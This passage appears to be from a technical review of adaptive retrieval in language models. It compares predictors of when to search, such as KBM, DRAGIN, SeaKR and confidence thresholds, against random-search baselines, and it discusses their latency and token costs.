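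The comparison within single sets doesn't rule out that the predictors detect some of the model's gaps. The published percentages imply that Life VQA has only 149 questions, so a difference of a point or so there could be chance. The hard predictor also searched for almost every question in Life VQA and Private VQA, which left little opportunity to show any skill in choosing when to search. For DeepSeek-VL, the hard predictor beat random searching by 1.4 points on Private VQA. On the Chinese part of Dyn-VQA, it beat random searching by 0.8 points, while the soft predictor did 1.6 points worse than random. A developer whose users ask both for captions and for current facts would still benefit from these predictors, but the results aren't good evidence that they found the boundary of either model's knowledge.

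### KBM and a measured random baseline

Zhang and colleagues did include random searching when they tested KBM on 11 sets of text questions. Qwen2-7B scored 53.41 on average without retrieval and 79.16 with it. The table gives KBM's scores next to the random scores they reported, and adds the interpolated value for comparison:

| Labels used to train KBM | Searched | KBM | Random, reported | Random, interpolated |
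|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 78.77 | 74.65 | 75.4 |
| Certainty | 86.5% | 79.22 | 77.72 | 78.1 |

The interpolation uses each dataset's own search rate before averaging. Most of the difference between the last two columns comes from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google search queries. At the accuracy version's search rate, the formula gives 58.0, while the reported random score is 51.20. A gap of seven points is very unlikely to arise by chance, even with only 500 questions, so the reported score may be wrong. Using the interpolated values reduces KBM's advantage from 4.1 to 3.4 points for accuracy labels and from 1.5 to 1.1 for certainty labels. The certainty version has less room to beat random searching because it searches for nearly every question.

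Unlike Chen and colleagues' predictors, KBM clearly beats random searching within single datasets. The accuracy version's gains, estimated by interpolation, are 8.0 points on WebQA, 6.8 on TriviaQA, 6.4 on the English SQuAD questions and 6.1 on SogouQA. SQuAD and SogouQA weren't in its training data, so the gains there can't come from memorising how those datasets were labelled. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, where retrieval changes the score by six points at most, it gains less than one point on each.

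But questions within a dataset also differ in kind. On FreshQA, which groups questions by how often their answers change, the accuracy version ran a search on 95% of the questions whose answers change fast, 92% of those whose answers change slowly and 76% of those whose answers never change. That is sensible, but anyone could make the same distinction without knowing which model would answer.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* tested how well the question alone predicts whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. It encoded each question with a small text encoder (22.7 million parameters) and trained a classifier on the result. Without access to Llama's activations, the classifier reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. The highest score, on ParaRel, fell to 0.58 when the training and test questions came from different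 subject areas. A probe on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70 under the same change. The probe's lead over the classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13, so the probe captured some information about the model itself, but its original score of 0.89 came mostly from the questions.

Features of the question can also be enough to decide whether to search. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) tested 27 of them, including the question's type and the popularity of the people or things it mentions. The final answers were about as good as those from other adaptive methods, and better on complex questions than those from methods based on the model's uncertainty.

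### Good answers from poor judges of knowledge

In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared 35 methods of deciding when to retrieve, using Llama-3.1-8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. They evaluated the final answers and, separately, how well each method distinguished the questions that the model answered correctly without documents from those it didn't.

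The two measures often ranked the methods differently. DRAGIN, which can search several times while the model writes an answer, had the best accuracy on TriviaQA at 66.6%, compared with 63.6% for never retrieving and 61.0% for always retrieving once. But its AUROC for predicting what the model knew was 0.52, close to chance. On SQuAD, SeaKR, which reads the model's internal states, had an AUROC of 0.77, but its final accuracy was 26.8%, below the 31.2% for always retrieving.

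SeaKR evidently searched for almost every question on SQuAD, so its ability to rank questions had no effect on its result. It averaged one search per question, and its yes-or-no decisions were right 82% of the time, which is also the share of questions that the model couldn't answer alone. DRAGIN made about two searches per question on TriviaQA, so its advantage probably came from better searches rather than better decisions about when to search.

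Simple measures of uncertainty did fairly well with fewer resources. The best one on TriviaQA scored 66.2% with 0.28 searches per question, while searching at random at the same rate would score 62.9%. This gain is somewhat overstated because the measure was picked as the best of 27 using the same questions. On the three sets of questions that need several facts, the best measure searched nearly every time and beat random searching by about one percentage point or less.

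### One predictor, two sets of documents

The documents can decide whether a predictor looks useful at all. Dong and colleagues gave the same TriviaQA questions to the same model, Qwen3-8B, with passages from two sources. One was a small pool of passages for each question that usually contained the answer. The other was an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The model searched when the probability it gave to its own closed-book answer was low, so its confidence in each question was the same in both tests. The table shows what happened with five passages per question:

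| | Small pools | Wikipedia index |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without passages | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Correct with five passages | 84.1% | 55.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 33.7% | 14.7% |
| Right answers spoiled | 3.7% | 13.2% |

The last two rows are shares of all questions. A perfect choice of when to retrieve would correct every answer that retrieval can correct and spoil none. It would beat the better of the two fixed policies by the smaller of these two shares, which is 3.7 points with the pools and 13.2 with Wikipedia. With a budget of two passages per question on average, the actual gain over the best policy that ignored the question was 1.1 points with the pools and 5.1 with Wikipedia.

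Confidence was more useful with the pools when searches were scarce. With an average of half a passage per question, using confidence to decide when to search scored 7.5 points higher than searching at random, because many questions had to go without a passage that would have helped. The same confidence scores can therefore look nearly worthless or quite valuable depending on the documents and the search budget, even though the model's knowledge stays the same.

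Newer models show a modest benefit from searching only when their confidence is low. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on six datasets. Each model gave a provisional answer with a stated confidence, and searched if the confidence was below a threshold. This method's average word-overlap score was 0.483, compared with 0.401 for never retrieving, 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.459 for searching at random at the same rate.

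Choosing which questions to search for may explain only part of the 0.024 advantage over random searching. GPT-5.5 searched for 98.5% of the questions, so it had almost no choice to make, but it still beat constant retrieval by 0.016 on average. On one dataset it searched for every question and still gained 0.015. These gains must have another cause, such as different prompts or variation between runs. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that their random baseline can't remove such effects because it reuses answers from the never-search and always-search runs. If the other two models had a similar boost, it would account for about two thirds of the advantage. More direct evidence also suggests that choosing has a small effect, since low confidence predicted which questions would benefit from retrieval with an AUROC of only 0.63.

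### The cost of deciding

Skipping searches doesn't always save time or tokens, because predicting when to skip them uses both. The method that Sah and colleagues tested retrieved 20% fewer passages than constant retrieval but used 28% more tokens, since the model had to write a provisional answer to every question. Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B took 107 milliseconds to write a closed-book answer to a TriviaQA question, and 132 milliseconds to search Wikipedia and answer with one passage. At those speeds, a system that chooses between no passage and one has to skip the search for about 81% of questions before it saves any time. When Dong and colleagues compared policies that took equally long, confidence still helped in only three of their seven combinations of model, questions and documents, and in all three the system skipped the search for most questions.

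A predictor that reads only the question needs less computation, because the model doesn't have to write an answer first. KBM's accuracy version made a third fewer searches than constant retrieval and reduced the average time per question by 11%, from 2,498 to 2,231 milliseconds. On Chen and colleagues' 600 mixed questions, Qwen-VL's soft predictor cut the time spent before answering from 619 to 428 seconds, and the hard one cut it to 598. With DeepSeek-VL, the soft predictor took 327 seconds and the hard one 387, even though the soft one searched more than twice as often. Differences in search engine speed between runs could explain this, so developers should measure the time saved on their own systems.
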